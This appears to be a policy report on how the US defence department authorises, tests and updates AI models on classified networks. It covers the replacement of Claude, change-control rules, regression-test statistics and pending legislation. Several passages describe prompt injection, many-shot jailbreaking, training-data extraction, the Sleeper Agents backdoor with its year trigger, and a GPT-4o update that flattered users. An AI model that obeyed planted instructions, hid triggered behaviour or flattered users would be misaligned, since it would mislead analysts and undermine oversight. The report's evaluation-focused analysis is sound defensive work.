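Several press reports described the eight companies as certified, but DoD's announcement does not mention an authorisation for any of them. DefenseScoop could not determine whether all eight were fully authorised or some were still going through the process, and Pentagon spokespeople did not answer its inquiry.

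The companies also sell different things. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle run clouds, NVIDIA is best known for its chips, and OpenAI, Google and xAI make models. A company could have an agreement and an authorised cloud but no model that analysts were allowed to use.

An agreement for one level of secrecy does not automatically extend to the next. OpenAI already had a deal for GenAI.mil in February but said it would need a separate agreement for classified networks, according to The Decoder's *Pentagon pushes AI companies to deploy unrestricted models on classified military networks*.

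Michael said that DoD wanted several suppliers because relying on one was irresponsible. Lauren Kahn, an analyst at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology and a former Pentagon adviser, told DefenseScoop that users who can compare answers from several models will learn the models' strengths and weaknesses faster. But somebody has to assess each model, so if the headquarters let its analysts choose among four chatbots, it would need an error rate for each one.

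### Whether DoD finished replacing Claude

By June DoD was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements for Claude on its classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). Michael told journalists on 10 September that about 90 per cent of the work had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month, according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026). Work on Maven Smart System, the Palantir platform the military uses to organise intelligence, had moved "months ago".

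On 5 October a DoD official told the BBC that the department "has ceased the use of Anthropic products" (*Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, carried by MyJoyOnline). A spokesperson made the same statement to MeriTalk (*DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*). By DoD's account, then, it had finished the replacement by early October, about five weeks after the 180-day deadline of 1 September.

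Other evidence makes this less certain. The BBC's sources said that Claude had still been in wide use a week earlier, including in operations against Iran. They also described it as embedded in Maven, which is hard to reconcile with Michael's claim that Maven had switched months before. According to Freedom Bunker, CNBC asked Michael in November whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all. He replied that it was not doing so "for sort of war activities", for supply chain activities or for the things Anthropic refuses to do, which does not rule out other uses. Claude has probably left the main operational systems, but it may remain on some DoD networks.

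DoD has said little about how it approved the replacements. Michael told reporters that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude, and found Grok much faster than either. Neither comparison measures accuracy. It would be more useful to know whether anyone has run the same reports through Claude and its replacements and counted the errors.

If Michael's dates are right, DoD was using OpenAI's models for classified work in Maven before it opened ChatGPT to its staff for unclassified work. One likely reason is that Maven already had an authorised platform, and a new model could inherit most of its controls from that platform. The unclassified service had to be ready for about three million people.

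### ChatGPT Mil

ChatGPT Mil, the unclassified service, has the best-documented approval of any of these products, although it is cleared only for Impact Level 5. On 9 February 2026, OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced a custom version of ChatGPT, "approved for the Department's unclassified work", in authorised government cloud infrastructure. DoD staff got access on 31 August, 203 days later, although the announcement could be read to mean that nothing was left to approve.

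Nextgov reports that work on the version for sensitive unclassified data began only in February, and that in June an OpenAI official still expected to deploy it in early July. It launched about eight weeks later than that, and neither OpenAI nor DoD has explained the delay.

A former defence official who took part in tests for GenAI.mil told Nextgov that the process was "arduous". The Defense Information Systems Agency builds the environment the model runs in, and the National Security Agency looks for ways attackers could get in or the model could get out. Staff also have to find computing power, track users and their security conditions, and anticipate what users will ask.

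The former official's account covers GenAI.mil in general, so the checks on ChatGPT Mil may have differed in detail. Most of the work it describes concerns security. Anticipating users' requests could lead to testing how well the model answers them, but the official did not mention an accuracy test or an acceptable error rate. OpenAI's published evaluations may have been part of the package, but no public account mentions them.

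The 203 days are nearly seven times DoD's 30-day goal for deploying new models. However, they run from OpenAI's announcement, not from a model's public release, and include building the product as well as checking it. The service launched with GPT-5.4 Terra, and GPT-5.6 Terra was due soon, according to DefenseScoop's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*. Three days after the launch, OpenAI published the system card for GPT-6 Astra.

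The version available to DoD staff is also more restricted than the commercial product. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home could replace four hours of work on government systems, partly because GenAI.mil cannot connect to other software or work inside an email inbox. This is a drawback, but the same restriction limits the damage a planted instruction could do.

### Objections to Grok

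DoD opened Grok to GenAI.mil users on the same day as ChatGPT Mil, more than eight months after it signed an agreement with xAI. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2026 that officials at several federal agencies had raised concerns about Grok's safety and reliability before DoD agreed to use it in classified settings.

DoD's later comments on Grok mostly concern its features. In its launch announcement, quoted by DefenseScoop, DoD promised "deep-thinking inference", several reasoning modes and reusable "playbooks", and Michael praised the model's speed. None of this would reassure an official who thought the model unreliable. Results from tests with planted instructions, or an error rate for summaries, would better address that concern. DoD may well have both, but it does not appear to have published either.

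### What is public and what is not

| Case | Level | What is known about the approval | Time taken | Not public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 on Microsoft's cloud, 2024 | Top Secret | The service was running before the agencies had accredited it | 18 months to build | Test results and any conditions on use |
| Claude through Palantir and Amazon, from 2024 | Impact Level 6 | DoD and cloud providers tested each new model | 18 months for the company's clearance | Who authorised it, the boundary, the scores, and the time the authorisation took |
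| Eight companies' agreements, May 2026 | Impact Levels 6 and 7 (planned) | DoD announced agreements to deploy | Not public | Which products have an authorisation, and from whom |
| ChatGPT and Grok in Maven, 2026 | Classified (exact level not public) | In use by September, according to Michael | Not public | Who authorised them, which versions, and what tests they passed |
| ChatGPT Mil, August 2026 | Impact Level 5 (unclassified) | Months of security testing | 203 days from the announcement | Who signed, the test results, and which version the testers examined |
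| Grok on GenAI.mil, August 2026 | Impact Level 5 (unclassified) | DoD's announcement indicates clearance | More than 8 months from the agreement | Who signed, and the test results |

These cases do not show whether a developer's evaluations have ever replaced required testing. The order in the California case shows that DoD ran its own tests on Claude, but not how much weight it gave them relative to Anthropic's. In the other cases, it is unclear how much, if at all, officials relied on system cards. The lack of published tests is weak evidence that none were run, because test results from a classified network would normally be secret.

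Nobody can calculate from the public record how often officials refuse a model, because companies announce their approvals but have little reason to announce refusals. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's refusal of Claude became public through a lawsuit and had nothing to do with test results. Other models may have failed an assessment without anyone outside the government hearing about it.

Continued use is weak evidence that the models work well. DoD relied on Claude for months after calling it a security risk, which suggests that users found it valuable and hard to replace. But if a model in Maven gave an analyst a false summary of a report, the report, the summary and any investigation would probably all be classified, so the public would be unlikely to learn of the error.

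## Model changes after authorisation

When ChatGPT Mil opened to DoD staff with GPT-5.4 Terra, its replacement was already on the way. An authorising official approves a system as it stands on a particular day, while AI companies release new models every few weeks or months. NIST wrote the rules for changing an authorised system mainly for servers and conventional software. They work well for some changes to a language model, but an update that made the headquarters' chatbot much less accurate could still count as minor.

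### The route for a change

Suppose the cloud provider offers the headquarters a newer version of the model. NIST's control catalogue and Risk Management Framework give the change this route:

1. Request. Under control CM-3, on configuration change control, the headquarters decides in advance which kinds of change need approval. The system owner then submits the new version as a proposed change.
2. Impact analysis. Under CM-4, staff work out how the change could affect security and privacy before anyone installs it. For a high-impact system they also try it in a separate test environment.
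3. Decision. The people responsible for change control approve or reject the request and record the decision. The owner and the authorising official also consider whether this is a significant change, which can require a new authorisation decision.
4. Retest. Staff check that the affected controls still work. After a significant change, an assessor may have to re-examine part or all of the system before the official signs again.
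5. Continuous monitoring. Under CA-7, the headquarters chooses what to measure, how often to measure it and who gets the results.

NIST counts a change as significant if it is likely to have a substantive effect on the system's security or privacy. Its examples include an upgraded application, but only if the upgrade is likely to have such an effect. An update that doubled the number of false summaries might have no substantive effect on security or privacy. The owner could then call it minor without breaking any rule, and nobody would notice the problem unless the headquarters had chosen to monitor accuracy.

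The authorising official can prevent unreviewed changes by attaching a condition to the authorisation. The condition could name the model's version and require any change to the weights, standing instructions, filters or tools to be submitted for a new decision. To avoid having to approve every minor edit to the instructions, the official could let the system owner approve small changes that pass an agreed test.

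### FedRAMP's notification rules

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) approves cloud services for unclassified federal data. Its rules do not govern Secret networks, but they are a useful comparison because they mention AI models. FedRAMP used to expect providers to get approval before a significant change. Under rules it introduced in 2025, providers mostly notify their customers instead.

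| FedRAMP's category | Example | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| Routine recurring | Ordinary patching | No special notice |
| Adaptive | Adding a model to an approved AI service, without exposing agencies' data to new services | Notify customers within ten business days after the change |
| Transformative | A new AI capability that uses agencies' data differently, for example by training on it | Notify customers at least 30 business days before, send final plans at least ten business days before, and report afterwards |
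| Impact categorisation | Moving a service from moderate to high impact | Get a new assessment |

FedRAMP revises its rules often, so these periods may change. Its categories of change depend largely on what happens to agencies' data and how much of the service changes. Replacing a model can count as an adaptive change even if the new model behaves very differently from the old one, because the data stay where they were.

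Notice after the event is reasonable if customers choose when to switch to the new model, but much riskier if the provider switches them automatically. In ten business days, the headquarters' 200 analysts would receive 8,000 summaries, possibly all from a model that nobody had tested on their reports. A contract could require earlier notice, a period in which both versions are available, and a right to stay on the old one.

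### Six changes to the chatbot

NIST's rules clearly cover a new tool and training on classified data. How they treat the other four changes depends on the headquarters' own plans. The FedRAMP column below is an interpretation that assumes a provider made the same change to an unclassified service.

| Change | Do NIST's rules clearly cover it? | FedRAMP's likely category | What to retest first |
|---|---|---|---|
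| New weights | Change control applies, but the change may not count as significant | Adaptive | Accuracy and planted instructions |
| New system prompt | Only if the headquarters listed prompts as needing approval | Routine or adaptive | Planted instructions and a sample of summaries |
| Altered safety filter | Yes, if the security plan relies on the filter | Adaptive | Attacks that the old filter stopped |
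| New tool | Yes | Adaptive, or transformative if data reach a new service | Permissions, and attacks aimed at the tool |
| Longer context window | No | Routine or adaptive | Long inputs containing hostile text |
| Fine-tuning on classified data | Yes | Transformative, if the data were unclassified | Everything, including whether the model reveals its training data |

Developers call the standing instructions the "system prompt". It may be a page of text in a settings file, which a contractor can edit in a minute. CM-3 leaves the headquarters to decide which changes need approval, so a plan that lists servers and software can look complete even if it omits the prompt. Yet deleting one sentence from the prompt could do more harm than replacing a server. In UK AISI's simulations, one explicit ban in the instructions prevented nearly all of Astra's attacks on outside targets.

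The safety filter is a harder case because analysts will often ask the headquarters to loosen it. A filter designed for the public may block an ordinary question about missiles. If the security plan lists the filter as the means of meeting a control, loosening it requires an impact analysis. If the filter is meant only to restrict topics, the owner could treat the change as a convenience, even though the filter may also have been stopping some planted instructions.

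A new tool brings new permissions and connections, which security assessors are used to examining. It also changes what an attack can achieve. Once the chatbot can send email, a planted instruction might make it send a summary to someone who should not have it. Earlier results on how often the model obeys planted instructions may still be useful, but they no longer indicate how much damage obeying one would do.

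The context window is the amount of text a model can take in at once. No rule clearly requires more scrutiny for lengthening it than for adding memory to a server, but a longer window lets more untrusted documents into each request. If one archived document in 1,000 is hostile and the chatbot picks documents at random, a request with ten documents has about a 1 per cent chance of including a hostile one. With 200 documents, the chance is about 18 per cent.

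Long context windows also make some new attacks possible. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024), Anil and colleagues filled prompts with up to 256 invented exchanges in which an assistant gave harmful answers. A handful of examples usually failed, but hundreds often led the model to continue the pattern. Passing a test with the old, shorter window would not show whether the model resists this attack.

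### Training on classified data

DoD is planning secure environments where AI companies could train models on classified data, according to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, which relays an MIT Technology Review report. Models on classified networks could already read secret documents to answer questions, but they did not learn from them. Under the plan, an accredited data centre would hold the data and a copy of the model. DoD would still own the data, and company staff would see it only rarely and with a clearance.

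The weights of a model trained on Secret reports would need at least the protection given to those reports, because querying the model might recover passages from the reports. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr and colleagues spent about $200 on queries to ChatGPT and recovered more than 10,000 passages that it had memorised word for word.

Training the model on archived reports also weakens the chatbot's most important access control, because the search tool's check on an analyst's permissions does not apply to what the model has learned. If the training data included reports from two restricted programmes, a user cleared for only one of them might receive details of the other. The safest arrangement is to train each variant only on material that all its users may read, and to leave everything else in the archive.

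DoD intends to train models first on unclassified data, such as commercial satellite images, to find out how well they perform. That trial cannot leak a real secret, but testers could use it to measure the risk of leaks by putting invented secrets into the training data and trying to extract them.

Fine-tuning can also affect behaviour that has no obvious connection with the new data. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on harmless instructions, and the share of harmful requests it complied with rose from about 5 per cent to more than 30 per cent. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, after which it gave disturbing answers to a set of unrelated questions about 20 per cent of the time. Both experiments used older models, and a careful developer would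 add training to protect the refusals. Even so, an official shouldn't assume that training a model on missile reports changes only its knowledge of missiles.

No public evaluation covers such a variant, and only cleared staff could run the developer's tests on it. DoD would have to set up some of that testing in the secure data centre or let the developer's cleared employees do it there.

Congress may bar contractors from training commercial models on government data. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes a provision, apparently in the Senate's defence bill, that would do this by changing procurement rules. A variant trained on that data would probably be allowed if it stayed inside DoD, but the company could not carry what the variant had learned into its public product.

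### How much updates alter behaviour

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), the best-known early study of updates, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the same questions. GPT-4's accuracy at distinguishing prime from composite numbers fell from 84 to 51 per cent, while GPT-3.5's improved. The share of GPT-4's programming answers that ran without editing fell from 52 to 10 per cent.

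Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that these results did not show a loss of ability. The study's first edition had tested GPT-4 only on prime numbers, and they argued that the model had mostly changed its default answer. Its code had stopped running largely because the newer version put formatting marks around it. Their objection is convincing about ability, but a customer may care just as much about behaviour. If the headquarters fed the chatbot's answers into another program, a few unexpected formatting marks could break that program.

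*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a GPT-4o update, released on 25 April 2025, that flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. The update combined several changes, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change looked helpful to OpenAI on its own, but the company thought that together they had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check.

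Before release, the update had done well in OpenAI's standard evaluations and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no deployment test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. It began withdrawing it on 28 April. Intelligence offices have particular reason to worry about sycophancy, because a chatbot might agree with an analyst's mistaken theory about a convoy, and the analyst would probably rate it highly for doing so.

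A model's answers can also get worse when its weights have not changed. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes faults in the software and servers that ran Claude in August and September of that year. One fault sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for a longer context window. It affected 0.8 per cent of that model's requests at first and 16 per cent in the worst hour. Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the decline that users were reporting, and its privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations they needed to examine. A developer would normally see no conversations from a Secret network.

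A matching digital fingerprint on the weights file doesn't prove that the chatbot behaves as it did last month. The headquarters also needs to record the version of the serving software, the settings and the hardware, and test the whole service after changing any of them.

More recent comparisons show large improvements and some declines. Astra caused unwanted outcomes far less often than Sol in OpenAI's simulated office work, but Opus 5.5 did worse than Opus 5 in long conversations about surveillance. Such results give an official reason to expect a new model to be better on average, but much less assurance about any particular task.

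### A regression test

The headquarters can find out what has become worse by having each new version summarise the same set of reports. It needs more reports to detect smaller changes.

Suppose the current version makes a serious error in 2 per cent of summaries, and the headquarters wants to know if a new version makes one in 4 per cent. It accepts a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and wants an 80 per cent chance (the test's "power") of detecting a real doubling. If each version summarises its own random sample, the usual approximation for the number of cases per version is:

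*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

Here *p*₁ is 0.02 and *p*₂ is 0.04. The value of *z*₁ is 1.96, for a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level, and *z*₂ is 0.84, for 80 per cent power. This gives:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.0196 + 0.0384) / 0.02² = 7.84 × 0.058 / 0.0004 ≈ 1,140

On average, the old version would fail about 23 of the 1,140 cases, and a version with twice the failure rate would fail about 46. If the old version failed exactly 23, the new one would have to fail at least 39 for the difference to be statistically significant.

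Smaller changes need far more cases:

| Rise in the error rate | Cases per version |
|---|---|
| 2% to 3% | About 3,820 |
| 2% to 4% | About 1,140 |
| 2% to 6% | About 370 |

Four hundred reports would be enough for an acceptance test but are too few here. With 400 cases per version, the chance of detecting a doubling from 2 to 4 per cent is only about 38 per cent. If the headquarters instead monitored the model by checking 100 summaries a week, it would need more than 11 weeks to collect 1,140, and by then the developer might have released another model.

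Running both versions on the same reports can reduce the number needed, because the comparison then depends only on reports where the versions differ. Around 400 would be enough if the new version repeats all the old errors and adds some of its own, but the requirement stays near 1,140 if their errors are unrelated. A small edit to the standing instructions may be close to the first case, but new weights could be close to the second, so planning for 1,140 is safer.

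A non-significant result is also weak evidence that the new version is no worse than the old one. If the old version failed 23 cases and the new one 30, the headquarters could not conclude that the new version was worse. But the 95 per cent interval for the change would run from a fall of 0.6 percentage points to a rise of 1.9, which would nearly double the failure rate. An official who wants evidence that a new version is no worse should set the largest acceptable rise in advance and check that the whole interval is below it.

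Testing for many kinds of error at once makes false alarms more likely. If the headquarters compared 20 independent kinds of error at the 5 per cent level, it would have a 64 per cent chance of at least one false alarm even if nothing had changed. It could treat most of these comparisons as prompts for a closer look, and block an update only for the two or three kinds of error that matter most.

Marking the summaries takes the most work. At the pace assumed for the acceptance test, one hour per summary, a team of ten would need nearly three weeks to mark 1,140 summaries. The headquarters can keep its marks for the old version, but it must mark every summary from the new one. A second language model could mark first and send doubtful cases to people, provided that analysts also check a random sample of the summaries it passed.

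If the contractor keeps adjusting the standing instructions until the chatbot passes, the chatbot's score on the fixed set will improve more than the chatbot itself. Hiding some of the set's reports from the contractor would limit this, as would adding new reports whenever analysts find a new kind of error.

### What fits into 30 days

In its January 2026 memorandum, the Department of War told its AI office to arrange a delivery schedule with vendors that would put the latest models in use within 30 days of public release. The department made this a primary criterion for buying models. In the same memorandum, it called for rapid updates across the whole force and set out plans to offer the GenAI.mil portal at every classification level, so its goal evidently includes classified networks.

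The order concerns what vendors and the AI office must make possible. It does not require an authorising official to sign by day 30, and an official who needs 60 days has not broken the authorisation rules. Officials will still face considerable pressure to sign quickly, because the memorandum orders monthly reports on deployment speed for its leading projects and a board can waive some of the department's own test requirements. In *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, the law firm Holland & Knight expects buyers to give more weight to how often a company updates its models, and expects less time for testing and authorisation.

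The following times are rough estimates for the headquarters' chatbot, on a cloud that already has an authorisation.

| Check | Time needed | Does it fit into 30 days? |
|---|---|---|
| Match the delivered weights to the developer's fingerprint | Hours | Yes |
| Scan the service and recheck the affected controls | Days | Yes, if the platform has automated most of the work |
| Rerun a stored set of planted instructions | Days | Yes |
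| Mark 1,140 summaries | Nearly three weeks for ten analysts | Yes, if the reports and analysts are ready |
| Adapt new attacks to the deployed system | Weeks | A first round only |
| Verify the developer's test records independently | Weeks | Only if the company agreed to give access before release |
| Trial with analysts on current work | Four weeks after installation | No |
| Full operational test | Months | No |
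| Show that varied attacks succeed less than once in 10,000 attempts | 30,000 clean attempts | No |

Several of these checks can run at the same time. But the 30 days start when the public model comes out, and the developer may still have to make the government variant. Someone then has to transfer the weights to the isolated network and get them running. If that takes ten days, the marking will finish in time only if it starts immediately and nothing goes wrong.

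Preparing before a release helps more than rushing afterwards. The headquarters can assemble the test reports, agree on what counts as a serious error, clear the outside testers and arrange access to the developer's records. It could also test an early copy if the developer supplied one. This preparation does not weaken the evidence, and most of it can be reused for the next model.

### Stale models and untested ones

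The argument for the 30-day target is that keeping an old model carries risk too. Judging by OpenAI's tests on simulated office work, an official who kept Sol for an extra six months out of caution would have kept the less safe model. Attackers also have longer to study an old model.

Whether to wait depends on how likely the new model is to be worse, and by how much. Suppose the chatbot writes 4,000 summaries a week and makes a serious error in 3 per cent of them (120). A new model might reduce that to 2 per cent (80) or raise it to 5 per cent (200). Switching at once would prevent 40 errors a week if the new model is better and add 80 a week if it is worse. Switching therefore leads to fewer expected errors as long as the chance that the new model is worse is below one in three.

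An official might well believe the chance is below one in three, given how often new models improve on old ones. Switching quickly and then monitoring closely could therefore be the better choice for a chatbot that only helps analysts find and skim reports.

The calculation is less useful when one failure can do lasting damage. A colleague can correct a bad summary, but nobody can recall a secret the chatbot has sent to the wrong person or undo a strike on the wrong place. If the chatbot can send messages, or if staff act on its summaries in a targeting meeting, the official has good reason to accept the older model's drawbacks until the tests are finished.

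The headquarters can often update the model for only some of its analysts. It could give the new version to 20 of its 200 analysts, keep the old one for the rest, and compare samples from both each week. The old version would stay installed so that staff could return to it within hours. This requires enough computing power to run two models, which may be scarce on a classified network, but it limits the harm from a bad update without keeping everyone on an outdated model.

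### Who can change a deployed model

These arrangements assume that the headquarters controls when its model changes. Anthropic's lawsuits over its designation as a supply chain risk tested that assumption. In a filing reported in Axios' *Anthropic*, the company told the federal appeals court in Washington that once its models are deployed, it cannot see how DoD uses them and has no technical means to control them or shut them down. It added that DoD can test each model before deploying it.

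The government argued, to the contrary, that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war. That is hard to believe of a copy already on an isolated network, because the network has no connection to Anthropic. The government did not rebut Anthropic's evidence on this point in the California case.

The government's concern is stronger for the next version of a model, because the developer trains that version and can decide before delivery what it will refuse to do. The appeals court majority accepted a form of this argument when it counted such training as manipulation of the product. DoD can partly address the concern by testing, because testers can find an open refusal by asking the model to do the task.

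Tests are less reliable against behaviour that someone has deliberately hidden. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert weaknesses when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. A tester who never tried 2024 would have found nothing wrong. The experiment is not evidence that any company has done this to a customer, but the possibility exists with every supplier. DoD's best protection is probably to keep the last approved version, so that it can refuse an update it doesn't trust.

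That protection also prevents the developer from repairing a deployed model, because the developer cannot reach it. OpenAI started to withdraw its flattering version of GPT-4o from the public service three days after releasing it. On the headquarters' network, someone would first have to notice the fault and describe it to the developer without revealing secrets. The developer would then have to produce a fix, the provider bring it onto the network, and the headquarters approve and test it.

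Delaying the repair of a security weakness can allow more attacks to succeed. Suppose that 50 hostile documents reach the chatbot each month, and that the attack they carry succeeds 8 per cent of the time against the existing model but 1 per cent of the time against the repaired one. Each month of delay would then allow an average of 3.5 additional successful attacks. The risk may rise after the developer repairs the public version, because attackers can compare the model before and after the repair and work out which weakness was fixed.

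Delaying updates occasionally helps. A headquarters that installed updates 30 days after release would never have received the version of GPT-4o that flattered users, because ordinary users would have discovered the problem first. This supports a short wait before adopting a new model, but not a slow response to a known weakness. The headquarters could keep a faster route for urgent repairs, running a small set of tests before installation and the full set afterwards. Filters outside the model suit this route because staff can replace one without changing the model's weights.

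Developers retire old models and eventually stop working on them, so the contract also needs to cover the end of a model's life. A frozen copy would keep running, but the headquarters might have nobody to repair it.

### The House's rapid deployment framework

A defence bill now before Congress would put the 30-day target into law. Section 1512 of the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (May 2026 text) would require the Secretary to set up an "Artificial Intelligence Model Rapid Deployment Framework". The framework would aim to have AI systems running on DoD's shared platforms within 30 days of becoming publicly available. Section 1512 of the previous year's act is a different provision.

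The section has five elements: a standard process for bringing in vendors and models, facilities for security testing, the ability to deploy at several classification levels, faster authorisation, and a register of deployed systems. Faster authorisation would include continuous monitoring, inheriting controls, and reusing documents from earlier authorisations. The register would record each system's version history, performance and security status.

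Although the committee wanted speed, its framework would still have to comply with all applicable test and evaluation requirements, and the security tests would include attacks on the AI system. The text neither allows nor forbids using developers' evaluations in place of those tests, and it doesn't define which changes to a model are significant. The AI office would measure how long it takes to evaluate, authorise, deploy and update systems, and report each year on progress towards the 30-day objective, but the draft does not require it to report how many updates made a system worse.

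Section 1512 would apply only to centrally managed platforms that serve several parts of DoD. It would not cover the headquarters' own chatbot, but it might cover the underlying model service if that service ran on a shared platform.

Section 1513 of the draft addresses model changes more directly than section 1512. It would give DoD a year to update its policies on autonomous weapons and on AI that materially influences decisions about the use of force, including target development. The new policies would need to set criteria and procedures for fielding a system rapidly after a material change to its software, models, data or operational context, and to provide for testing in proportion to the risk. The committee left DoD to decide what makes a change material. If staff used the chatbot's summaries to choose targets, section 1513 could matter more for the chatbot than section 1512.

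The House Armed Services Committee approved the bill, including the framework, by 44 votes to 12 on 4 June (MeriTalk, *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*). The framework was still section 1512 in the approved version (JED, *House Armed Services Committee Approves FY 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*, 2026). The full House passed the bill on 22 July, largely along party lines. Eight days earlier, the Senate had failed to open debate on its own version because Democrats objected to the total spending and to military action against Iran (MeriTalk, *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*).

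Staff from the two chambers began reconciling the bills in September without waiting for a Senate vote. According to The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026), a final act was still likely in mid-November, but probably only after negotiators removed or changed various partisan House provisions. The framework is not an obvious candidate for removal, since the main disputes concern spending, Iran and contractors' rights. The Senate bill also appears to include a separate requirement, which Field lists as section 1622, for standard risk-management procedures and documents across DoD. If that requirement survived, officials might find it easier to reuse one another's assessments of a new model.

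By early December the bill was in final negotiations, and congressional leaders were considering combining it with a government funding bill, according to Common Dreams' *House Progressives Renew Push to Strip US-Israeli Military Integration From NDAA*. Section 1512 was therefore not yet law, and it is uncertain whether the final text will keep it. If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, the proposal will lapse and the 30-day target will remain department policy, which a later Secretary could change with another memorandum.
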